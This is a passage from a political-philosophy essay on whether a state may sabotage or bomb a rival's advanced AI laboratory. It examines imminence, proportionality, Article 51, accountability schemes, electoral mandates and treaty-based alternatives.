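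Force that won't work isn't necessary either. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects depend on data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. If they are right about the supply chains, State A has a reason not to bomb, because blocking supplies would kill far fewer people.

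#### Imminence

In 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American statesman Daniel Webster later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still quote this as the test of imminence.

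The test makes sense for steamships and armies, because when an attack is about to happen, the attacker has already decided, the evidence is usually plain, and there is no time to try anything else. But a government that waits until an AI disaster is about to happen may be too late to stop it.

The Bush administration made a similar argument in 2002 about terrorists and states with weapons of mass destruction. It said that a greater threat makes a stronger case for acting early, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack" (quoted in Steinberg, *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy*, 2016). The United States invaded Iraq the next year and found no active nuclear weapons programme and no stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons (*The Future of Preemption*, The American Interest, 2005). The argument had some merit, but a government that acts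 before an attack is imminent has to rely much more on its own predictions.

Hendrycks and Khoja offer a substitute for imminence. They think a state would clearly be justified in disrupting a rival's project once that project had a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human involvement. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. One of their critics, David Abecassis, thinks the gap could be days or weeks.

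A rival would also have to know that the laboratory had reached this point. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI, a research institute that regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous, objects that the proposed limits on AI development are unclear and that nobody can monitor them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that inspections and other verification would help. Like Delaney, they add that vague threats can still deter. Both points are reasonable, but a vague limit is better at deterring a rival than at justifying an attack, because an engineer can hardly be expected to know that she has made herself liable to force if the people using it have deliberately left the limit unclear.

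In principle, it seems right that imminence matters only as a sign that force is necessary, and that State A may therefore act at the last moment when acting would still work. But if Mazarr is correct about the thousand small steps, nobody will know which moment is the last, and a frightened government is likely to think several times that it has come.

### Proportionality and who makes the estimate

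Suppose, using invented numbers, that State A's analysts think the machine has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would kill 1 billion people, and that a raid would reduce this chance to 1 per cent. They also think the raid would kill 200 people and add a 2 per cent chance of a war that would kill 50 million. A second team agrees about the raid and the war but thinks both probabilities of disaster are 100 times lower.

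| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster without a raid | 5% | 0.05% |
| Chance of disaster after a raid | 1% | 0.01% |
| Expected lives saved | 40 million | 400,000 |
| Deaths in the raid | 200 | 200 |
| Expected deaths from war | 1 million | 1 million |
| Balance | About 39 million lives saved | About 600,000 lives lost |

The first team can defend the raid as overwhelmingly proportionate, while the second should regard it as a catastrophe in its own right. They disagree only about how dangerous the machine is. The raid's expected benefit equals its expected harm if it reduces the chance of disaster by about a tenth of a percentage point. The first team could therefore have overestimated the reduction by a factor of ten and still be right to recommend the raid, but not by a factor of fifty. Well-informed people could easily differ by more than that, because there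 is no record of past superintelligences from which to work out the true figure.

A positive balance of expected lives is also not enough to justify the raid. If the first team had overestimated the danger by a factor of 30, the raid would save about 1.3 million expected lives and lose 1 million. Few people would think that State A may kill the cleaner and risk a world war for a net gain of about 300,000 expected lives, especially when that figure is a guess.

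Who makes the estimate therefore matters a great deal. State A's government may exaggerate the danger because it would also like to cripple a competitor. It may take the risk of war too lightly if it expects most of the fighting to happen elsewhere. The laboratory's leaders have the opposite incentives and are no more trustworthy.

Even an honest state may launch a raid that isn't worthwhile. Suppose ten states each make a careful estimate, and any one of them can launch a raid on its own. The raid will happen if the most alarmed state thinks it worthwhile, even if the other nine have correctly concluded that it isn't. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. State A therefore has a reason to find out what other states think before it acts, and to worry if they have seen the same evidence and disagree.

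This is also why self-defence doesn't defeat Abizadeh's argument. An attacker has no right to vote on whether people may defend themselves, but State A can't rely on that principle when the dispute is over whether anyone is attacking and only State A has been asked.

### Article 51 and the householder

James objects that Abizadeh's answer about the obnoxious neighbour misses the point of Miller's analogy, in which the house represents a state. If the house represents a state, the law that governs both householders must also have a counterpart, and for State A the obvious candidate is international law.

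Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, an exception to the Charter's ban on force, preserves the right of states to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. States must immediately report to the Council what they have done. The article resembles the law on intruders in some ways. It is a public rule, applies to both State A and State B, and doesn't require anyone to ask an attacker's permission.

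The engineers had much less to do with making Article 51, though. Governments wrote the Charter in 1945, and they can't amend it without the agreement of all five permanent members of the Security Council. If State B is a democracy, its engineers can at least vote for a government that might try to change it. If it isn't, they have no say in the rule. Abizadeh would presumably deny, as he does about border control, that this amounts to democratic delegation. So even if State B had fired missiles at State A, Article 51 would give State A a weaker democratic justification than the Criminal Code gives a Canadian householder.

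State B hasn't fired any missiles, and training an AI system isn't an armed attack. Many lawyers think a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer would extend this to a danger that might appear in a few years. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it said it was defending itself against the nuclear weapons Iraq would otherwise build. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

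State A is therefore more like a householder who breaks into the cellar next door and destroys the fireworks than one who pushes an intruder out. A householder doesn't normally need to do this, because domestic law forbids people to store explosives under a block of flats and she can call the fire inspectors. The Security Council is the closest equivalent to those inspectors between states. It can authorise force against a threat to the peace without waiting for an armed attack, but any permanent member can veto its decisions. State B can therefore block authorisation if it is a permanent member or has a friend among them.

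State A might still be justified in acting even if Article 51 doesn't cover prevention. A householder who was sure that the cellar was about to explode could break in first and argue about it later, and most people would be grateful to her. But State A could not then argue that the engineers have already had a say through the law. It would be using force on them on its own authority, which is what Abizadeh thinks needs justifying.

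Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments come to understand superintelligence, so that states can justify sabotage diplomatically and to their own people without difficulty. They may well be right, but justifying sabotage to other governments and to State A's voters doesn't justify it to the people in the data centre. How the norms change also matters. If powerful states simply sabotage each other's projects until everyone gets used to it, the engineers will have no part in making the new rule. They may have some part in it if State B negotiates a treaty that limits dangerous AI research and says who may enforce it.

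### Accountability before and after

Allen Buchanan, whose distinction between legitimacy and authority James uses, has proposed a way to control preventive force together with the political scientist Robert Keohane. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, discuss military action against harms that are neither happening nor imminent. They start from the basic human rights of all people, not only those of one country's citizens, and argue that such action can be justified only within institutions that hold states to account. Their scheme works roughly as follows:

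1. A state that wants to use preventive force enters into a contract with a diverse group of other states.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council before acting, and agrees in advance to let an impartial body judge the action afterwards.
3. If the Security Council blocks the action, the state can take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own procedures for holding it to account.
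4. After the action, the impartial body examines whether what the state said was accurate and whether the force it used was proportionate. It also examines what the opponents of the action said.
5. Depending on what it finds, either the state that acted or the states that opposed it may face sanctions.

The scheme addresses the problem of the two teams of analysts. A government that expects others to check its figures has a reason not to exaggerate them, and one that wants to block a raid has to consider what will happen if it is wrong. The scheme also requires State A to persuade others. Lango applies just war principles to preventive war and doubts that a state acting alone can satisfy them.

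The obvious objection is that delay may be fatal. If Abecassis is right and State A has only days, the laboratory could finish its machine while diplomats were still negotiating. Presenting the evidence in public would also warn State B, which could move the project or guard it better, and it might expose the spies who supplied the evidence. A veto could be as deadly as a delay. The coalition of democratic states is meant to bypass the veto, but if State B isn't a democracy, the states judging the case may all be friendly to State A.

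How serious this is depends on how quickly the danger develops. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that there would be months or years, State A has time to show its evidence to somebody, and lack of time would be a poor excuse. Even if the last stage took only days, governments would have known for years that it might come. They could agree beforehand on what evidence would be enough and who would review it, as hospitals plan for emergencies before patients arrive.

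The raid is also hard to judge afterwards. If it succeeds, there is no disaster, but by the first team's own estimate there was a 95 per cent chance of no disaster anyway, so the impartial body can't learn much from the outcome. It would have to study the laboratory's records and the system itself, and a bomb may have destroyed both. State A therefore has a reason to prefer methods that leave the evidence intact, and to hand over its own intelligence files afterwards whether or not they support what it did.

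Buchanan and Keohane later became more sceptical of letting a coalition of democracies authorise force. Their *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* focuses more on arrangements under which a state agrees in advance to let others intervene on its territory in certain circumstances. Suppose State A and State B both signed a treaty letting inspectors enter any large data centre and shut down a project that had passed an agreed limit. If the inspectors then closed the laboratory, the engineers would be in much the same position as the Lazylanders who had invited foreign police onto their roads. The engineers might dislike the decision, but their own government would have accepted the rule, and they could campaign against it if State B allowed them to.

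A treaty like this would also be a natural way for State A to fulfil Abizadeh's dynamic duties. If State A had no time to ask anyone before the first raid, it would afterwards have to offer State B a share in making the rule for the next one, and open its own laboratories to the inspectors too.

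## Can an elected mandate at home supply what foreigners are owed?

Negotiating such a treaty could take years, and State A's ministers may think they already have all the democratic authority they need. They won a fair election, most of their voters want the project stopped, and those voters can vote them out if the decision turns out badly. Someone could accept everything Abizadeh says about coercion and still reply that State A has done what democracy requires, because a democratic government made the decision.

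### What an election transfers

An election authorizes the winners to use the powers of an office for a limited time. That authority comes from all the citizens, including those who voted for somebody else, because they could all take part under the same rules. It covers only what those citizens had the power to decide together. A village can elect a council to run its car park, but even a unanimous vote wouldn't entitle the council to close a pub in the next village.

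The same basic objection applies to State A's mandate. Its voters have no authority over the engineers in State B, so they can't give their government any. Property law has a similar rule, under which someone who doesn't own a car can't make a buyer its owner.

Perhaps elections don't transfer anything, and citizens should obey an elected government simply because each had an equal say in choosing it. That doesn't help State A either, since the engineers had no say.

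State A could reply that its voters do hold one power over outsiders, because anyone may defend herself against a person who is about to kill her. Each voter can ask her government to exercise this right for her, as a frail woman can ask her neighbour to hold off a burglar, but the election adds very little to this argument. The neighbour may stop the burglar without being elected, and an unelected government may also protect its people. The election determines who acts for State A's citizens, but it can't make the laboratory more dangerous or make the cleaner liable to be killed, so State A's case still depends on the conditions for defensive force.

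### Seventy-seven million votes

On election night in 2024, Donald Trump claimed an "unprecedented and powerful mandate". Montanaro (2024) pointed out in *Trump falls just below 50% in popular vote* that he had won slightly less than half the vote, with the second-closest margin since 1968. They disagreed about how strong his mandate was among Americans. A landslide might have strengthened his claim to carry out his programme at home, but it would have given him no more authority over anyone abroad.

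According to the Council on Foreign Relations, 77,284,118 people voted for Donald Trump in 2024. The United Nations (2024) put the world's population that year at 8.2 billion, so about 0.94 per cent of the world voted for him. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) estimates the American population at about 342.6 million. Even if every American had voted for him, that would have been only about 4 per cent of the world.

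These percentages prove nothing on their own, because what matters is whether the people State A coerces could take part, not how many other people did. A president chosen by 0.94 per cent of the world may still change the opening hours of American national parks. And if 60 per cent of the world's people lived in State A and all of them voted for the raid, the engineers in State B still wouldn't have had a vote. The figures are a good answer only to the view that a leader speaks for humanity because millions of people elected him.

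### Five arguments for the mandate

Even if State A's voters can't transfer authority over foreigners, an elected government might give foreigners some of what they would get from taking part. There are at least five ways to argue for this.

#### Public reasons

Elected governments have to defend their policies to parliament and journalists, and foreigners can follow these debates. An engineer in State B might learn more about the case for a raid from State A's newspapers than she learns about her own government's plans.

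Buchanan and Keohane give this argument some support. They think liberal democracies are relatively reliable judges of when to intervene abroad, partly because they have free media and accurate information. But they add that democratic procedures make leaders answer to their fellow citizens and not to foreigners, so leaders may underestimate how much an intervention will harm other people. An opposition politician in State A who wants to damage a minister will probably win more votes by showing that the raid will be expensive than by showing that it will kill too many cleaners in State B.

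For this argument to work, State A would have to publish its evidence before acting, give reasons that treat people in State B as equals, and answer their objections. "It will keep our companies ahead" may persuade voters in State A, but it gives the cleaner no reason to accept the raid. State A could probably do all of this for a ban on chip exports. It could do some of it before an attack it had openly threatened, and none of it before secret sabotage. Even if State A met every condition, people in State B would get reasons and perhaps a hearing, but no share in the decision.

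#### Shared interests

In 1765 the British Parliament imposed a stamp tax on the American colonies, which elected none of its members. Thomas Whately, a Treasury official, defended the tax by pointing out that most people in Britain couldn't vote either. He thought Parliament still represented them, because each member sat for the whole nation and not just for the place that elected him. This idea became known as virtual representation.

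Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, answered that the theory works only if people with votes share the interests of people without them. A tax on the people of Leeds, which had no MP of its own, would also fall on voters who lived nearby, so those voters had a reason to resist it. A tax on Americans could cost British voters nothing, and it might even keep British taxes down.

State A's voters share one very important interest with people in State B, which is not being killed by an AI system. But their interests in the raid itself differ, because most of the dead would be in State B, while State A's companies might gain from losing a competitor. State A's mandate is therefore more like Parliament's claim to represent Boston than its claim to represent Leeds.

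State A could bring these interests closer together by applying the same rule at home, shutting down any domestic laboratory that passes the limit at which it would attack a foreign one. Its voters would then have a reason to care whether the limit was too strict, because their own jobs might depend on it. They would have less reason to care how violently State A enforced the limit abroad, unless it was also prepared to bomb data centres at home. Even if the interests of voters and foreigners matched perfectly, State A would still have set the rule without asking the foreigners, just as Ana wrote a fair cleaning rota without asking Ben.

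#### A division of labour

Parents look after their own children, and most children do better this way than if every adult tried to look after all of them equally. Perhaps governments should divide their work in the same way. State A's government would act for its own people and leave State B's people to State B's government.

Abizadeh could accept much of this, since he thinks there are good reasons to have separate states. But a division of labour also limits what each party may do. A lawyer should fight for her own client and leave the other side to its own lawyer, but she may not break into the other lawyer's office. Similarly, if the division of labour makes State B's government responsible for State B's people and territory, that is a reason against the raid.

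The scheme also works badly when one state's decisions constantly affect people in others. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, the international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti (2013) compares states in the past to large estates separated by rivers or deserts, and states today to small flats in a tower block of two hundred families. The tower block comparison fits the laboratory, which puts people in other states at risk.

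Subsidiarity, another principle that Abizadeh discusses, counts against State A. It assigns each matter to the smallest political unit that can control it effectively. A machine that could kill people everywhere may well be beyond the control of any small unit. Subsidiarity would then assign it to a larger body that includes both states, rather than to State A alone.

State A might answer that State B has failed in its duty by letting the laboratory endanger everyone. If a nurse abandons her ward, a nurse from the next ward should step in, and similar reasoning could justify State A in acting. But the second nurse has to look after the patients on the abandoned ward, and she can't sacrifice them to save her own. State A would likewise have to give the lives of people in State B as much weight as those of its own citizens, which isn't what its voters elected it to do.

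#### Representation by their own governments

People in State B already have a government, with diplomats and a seat at the United Nations. States usually settle fishing quotas and flight routes by negotiating with one another, and few people think a Portuguese sailor needs a vote in Norway. State A could say that it owes the engineers only talks with the government that represents them.

But that government would have to speak for its people, and State A would have to listen to it before acting. If State B is a dictatorship, an engineer who could go to prison for criticising the regime has little reason to think its ambassador represents her. Even an elected government might speak for the laboratory, which it may have paid for, but not for the families next door. State B's diplomats also cannot represent the hospital patients in a third country.

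Even if State B's government does represent the engineers, the argument helps State A only if that government agrees to the raid. If it objects, the engineers' representative has refused permission, and if State A sabotages the project in secret, it hasn't asked their representative at all. If State B's government does agree, State A hardly needs a mandate from its own voters.

#### Delegation

If the four flatmates had asked Ana to write the rota, Ben could hardly complain that she wrote it alone. Abizadeh similarly allows citizens to control their border alone if institutions accountable to both citizens and foreigners have delegated that control to them, for reasons addressed to everyone. He doesn't discuss attacks on foreign laboratories, but the same reasoning could apply to them.

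State A would need permission to act from a body in which people in State B had a part. The nearest thing to such a body is the Security Council. Buchanan and Keohane criticize it because its members hold their most important negotiations in secret, no court can review its decisions, and a permanent member that misuses its veto is unlikely to face consequences.

They nevertheless judge the Council legitimate, because they think people need some institutions that are far from perfect. By their standard, an international institution must not persist in serious violations of basic human rights. It must do roughly what it claims to do and bring benefits that people couldn't get without it. They also look for reliable information, enough openness for others to hold the institution to account, and an ability to revise its goals.

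By this standard, a Security Council resolution would give State A a strong claim to legitimacy. State A would still not meet Abizadeh's standard, because the engineers have almost no influence over the Council. But State A has no such resolution, so it meets neither standard. Its own election can't make up for that, just as Ana couldn't appoint herself by holding a vote among her friends from work.

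### When voters don't know

State A's mandate may be weak even at home. Suppose its government campaigned on hospitals and taxes and never mentioned AI. It still has general authority to deal with whatever comes up, because nobody expects a government to call an election before responding to each crisis. But it can't say voters chose this policy. Even if the plan was in its manifesto, a voter who wanted lower taxes would have had to vote for the sabotage too.

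Secrecy weakens the mandate further. Neither State A's citizens nor the engineers can examine reasons that the government hasn't published, and voters can't punish ministers for an operation they have never heard of. The government keeps its legal authority, which may be all its officials need, but it loses the public scrutiny that made its mandate seem relevant to foreigners.

Democracies accept some secrecy. Citizens can openly debate a law on undercover policing without knowing which gang the police have infiltrated. State A's parliament could similarly pass a public law that sets out when the government may sabotage a foreign project, lets a small committee see each order, and requires ministers to publish the orders after five years. This would restore much of the mandate at home. The engineers could also learn from the law what might put them at risk, although they would still have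 no part in making it.

### What could supply the missing justification

State A could give people in State B more than this only through arrangements that include them. These may be too slow for an emergency, and they may let the people who create a danger block any action against it. The table compares five possibilities.

| Arrangement | Can State A use it in an emergency? | Can State B's government block it? |
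|---|---|---|
| Joint rules agreed in advance | Yes, if they already exist | It can refuse to sign, and may be able to withdraw |
| A hearing in State A's own procedures | Yes, in a shortened form | No |
| Enforcing only norms that State B's people share | Yes, if a norm already covers the danger | Not easily, once it has accepted the norm |
| Votes for outsiders | Only on rules made beforehand | Only if the voting system requires its agreement |
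| Review and compensation | Yes, because they come afterwards | No, though it can keep investigators away from the site |

Giving people a vote need not give them a veto, because they can vote and lose. State A could give people in State B a share in making the rules without giving the laboratory's founder the power to block their enforcement.

#### Joint rules

Buchanan and Keohane designed their precommitment regimes for fragile democracies that fear a violent coup. An elected government signs a contract that allows a group of other states to intervene if a specified kind of violence breaks out. It signs as the agent of its people, who are the real party to the contract. Dictators can't sign, since they might use the arrangement to stay in power. A legitimate government may cancel the contract at any time, but people who have just overthrown that government may not. The Security Council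 can strike down the contract with nine votes out of fifteen, and no permanent member has a veto.

In a treaty on AI, a right to cancel at any time would be a serious weakness, because State B could withdraw the day before its laboratory reached the limit. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. States could agree on a longer notice period for AI and let inspections continue until that period ended.

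State B could also refuse to sign. State A might persuade it by offering chips, or by opening its own laboratories to the same inspectors. If State B still refuses, a treaty among other countries may show that many people consider the limit reasonable, but it doesn't give the engineers a part in setting it. If State B is a dictatorship and does sign, State A has the consent of the regime but not necessarily of its people.

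#### A hearing in State A

Benvenisti argues in *AJIL Symposium* (2013) that a government should act as a trustee for humanity as well as for its own people. His first ground is self-determination, since people can't control their own lives if foreign governments make decisions that shape those lives without ever listening to them. His second is that all human beings have equal worth, and a government that believes this should be able to say why it treats foreigners differently. His third is that the earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps part of it for itself owes the others an explanation.

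He deliberately keeps the resulting duties small. A state must consider the interests of foreigners whom its policies may affect, let them speak in its own procedures, and accommodate them when it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe, it may have to accept some loss. It may still favour its own citizens. It has these duties even towards states that don't return them.

Benvenisti's theory covers more people than Abizadeh's but gives them less. The hospital patient in a third country would get a hearing even though the raid affects her without coercing her, while the engineers would get a hearing but no vote. A chapter in *Membership within and beyond Borders* offers some support for this arrangement. It distinguishes who should decide from how they should decide, and argues that other people's interests often matter more to the second question. A small committee that appoints a lecturer,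 for example, should consider the colleagues who will work with her, even if they have no vote.

A government might call itself a trustee of humanity to justify bombing the laboratory. According to Tel Aviv University, the idea of sovereignty as trusteeship once helped to justify a paternalistic approach to conquered peoples and reinforced their exploitation. Benvenisti replies that his version of the idea restricts what powerful states may do and doesn't license them to intervene in other countries. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. In *Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2026) argues that the opinion supports his view that a state is responsible to more than its own people. But the Court was writing about fairness between generations, and the phrase gives State A no authority to use force.

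State A could easily hold a hearing on a rule about chips by publishing a draft and inviting foreign companies and laboratories to comment. It can't do this before a surprise raid, but it could appoint someone with a security clearance to argue for the people in State B before ministers decide. British courts use special advocates in a similar way when a case involves secret evidence. The advocate might ask why the attack can't wait until the building is nearly empty, or how reliable the main informant is. She would be a poor substitute for the engineers, because State A would choose her and she couldn't speak to them. But she could do her work in an afternoon, and State B's government couldn't stop her.

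#### Norms that State B's people share

Two human rights covenants of 1966 recognise all peoples' right to self-determination. On one reading of this right, a state may not impose its own laws on people abroad, however good its intentions, but it may enforce norms that those people have accepted through treaties or customary international law. The United States could then prosecute a Liberian for torture committed in Liberia, because international law already forbids torture there. China couldn't apply Hong Kong's security law to Samuel Chu in Los Angeles, because Americans have never accepted its limits on political speech.

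This would suit a government that needs to act quickly, since it requires no new institution or last-minute vote, though it does require a norm that fits. Customary law already obliges states to take reasonable care that activities on their territory don't cause significant harm abroad, so State A could demand that State B regulate the laboratory. If State B refused, State A might be entitled to take countermeasures, which means temporarily suspending some of its own obligations towards State B, for example by freezing assets or restricting trade. But this duty falls on State B, not on the engineers, and it doesn't specify how powerful an AI system may be.

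Agreeing on a norm also doesn't settle who may enforce it. The engineers may sincerely agree that nobody should build a machine that could kill everyone. They can still object when a rival state decides that theirs is such a machine and sends missiles to destroy it.

#### Votes for outsiders

Abizadeh suggests several ways to give foreigners a vote on borders, some much more modest than a world parliament. Countries with especially close ties, such as the United States and Mexico, could run joint institutions for their common border, or one country could let the other's citizens take part in its border decisions.

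A worldwide vote for the American president would be far more ambitious, and *Membership within and beyond Borders* argues that it would be unworkable. Its author, an Italian citizen living in Britain in 2016, thought that year's American election mattered more than the Brexit referendum, but felt worse about having no vote on Brexit. This was partly because Britain could easily have let long-term residents from the European Union vote, and was changing the terms on which they had moved there. The United States couldn't have let the whole world vote without wrecking the present system of states. The chapter concludes that the United States did no wrong by not trying, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

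That is persuasive about presidential elections, but foreigners could vote on something much smaller. Beckman notes that any association can be democratic, including a chess federation or a scout club, so a joint agency for AI safety could have its own electorate. He would give people a vote only on rules meant to regulate what they do, and such an agency would make rules of that kind.

The difficulty is how to count the votes. Suppose State A has 300 million people and State B has 60 million. If a simple majority of all voters decides, people in State B could lose every time. If both states must approve every rule, each can block any limit on its own laboratory. The two states could avoid both problems by adding representatives from other countries, so that neither could impose or block a rule alone. The agency could then set limits and appoint inspectors years before anyone needed them.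 It could also decide in advance who may order a raid, since it couldn't hold a vote on one in the middle of the night.

#### Review and compensation

However little time State A has before a raid, it can submit to an investigation and pay compensation afterwards. It should commit itself to both in advance, because a government that has just bombed the wrong building has little reason to appoint people to judge it. *The Preventive Use of Force* proposes such a commitment for the investigation. State A could also pay into a fund that an outside body controls. The cleaner's family could then claim from the fund without first persuading State A that it had made a mistake.

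Without such a fund, they might have to rely on State A's courts. In 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum that it believed was linked to chemical weapons. The owner, a Saudi businessman, denied this and sued in American courts. The courts dismissed his claims without deciding whether the government had been right about the factory, because they thought such decisions belonged to the elected branches, which he had no vote in electing.
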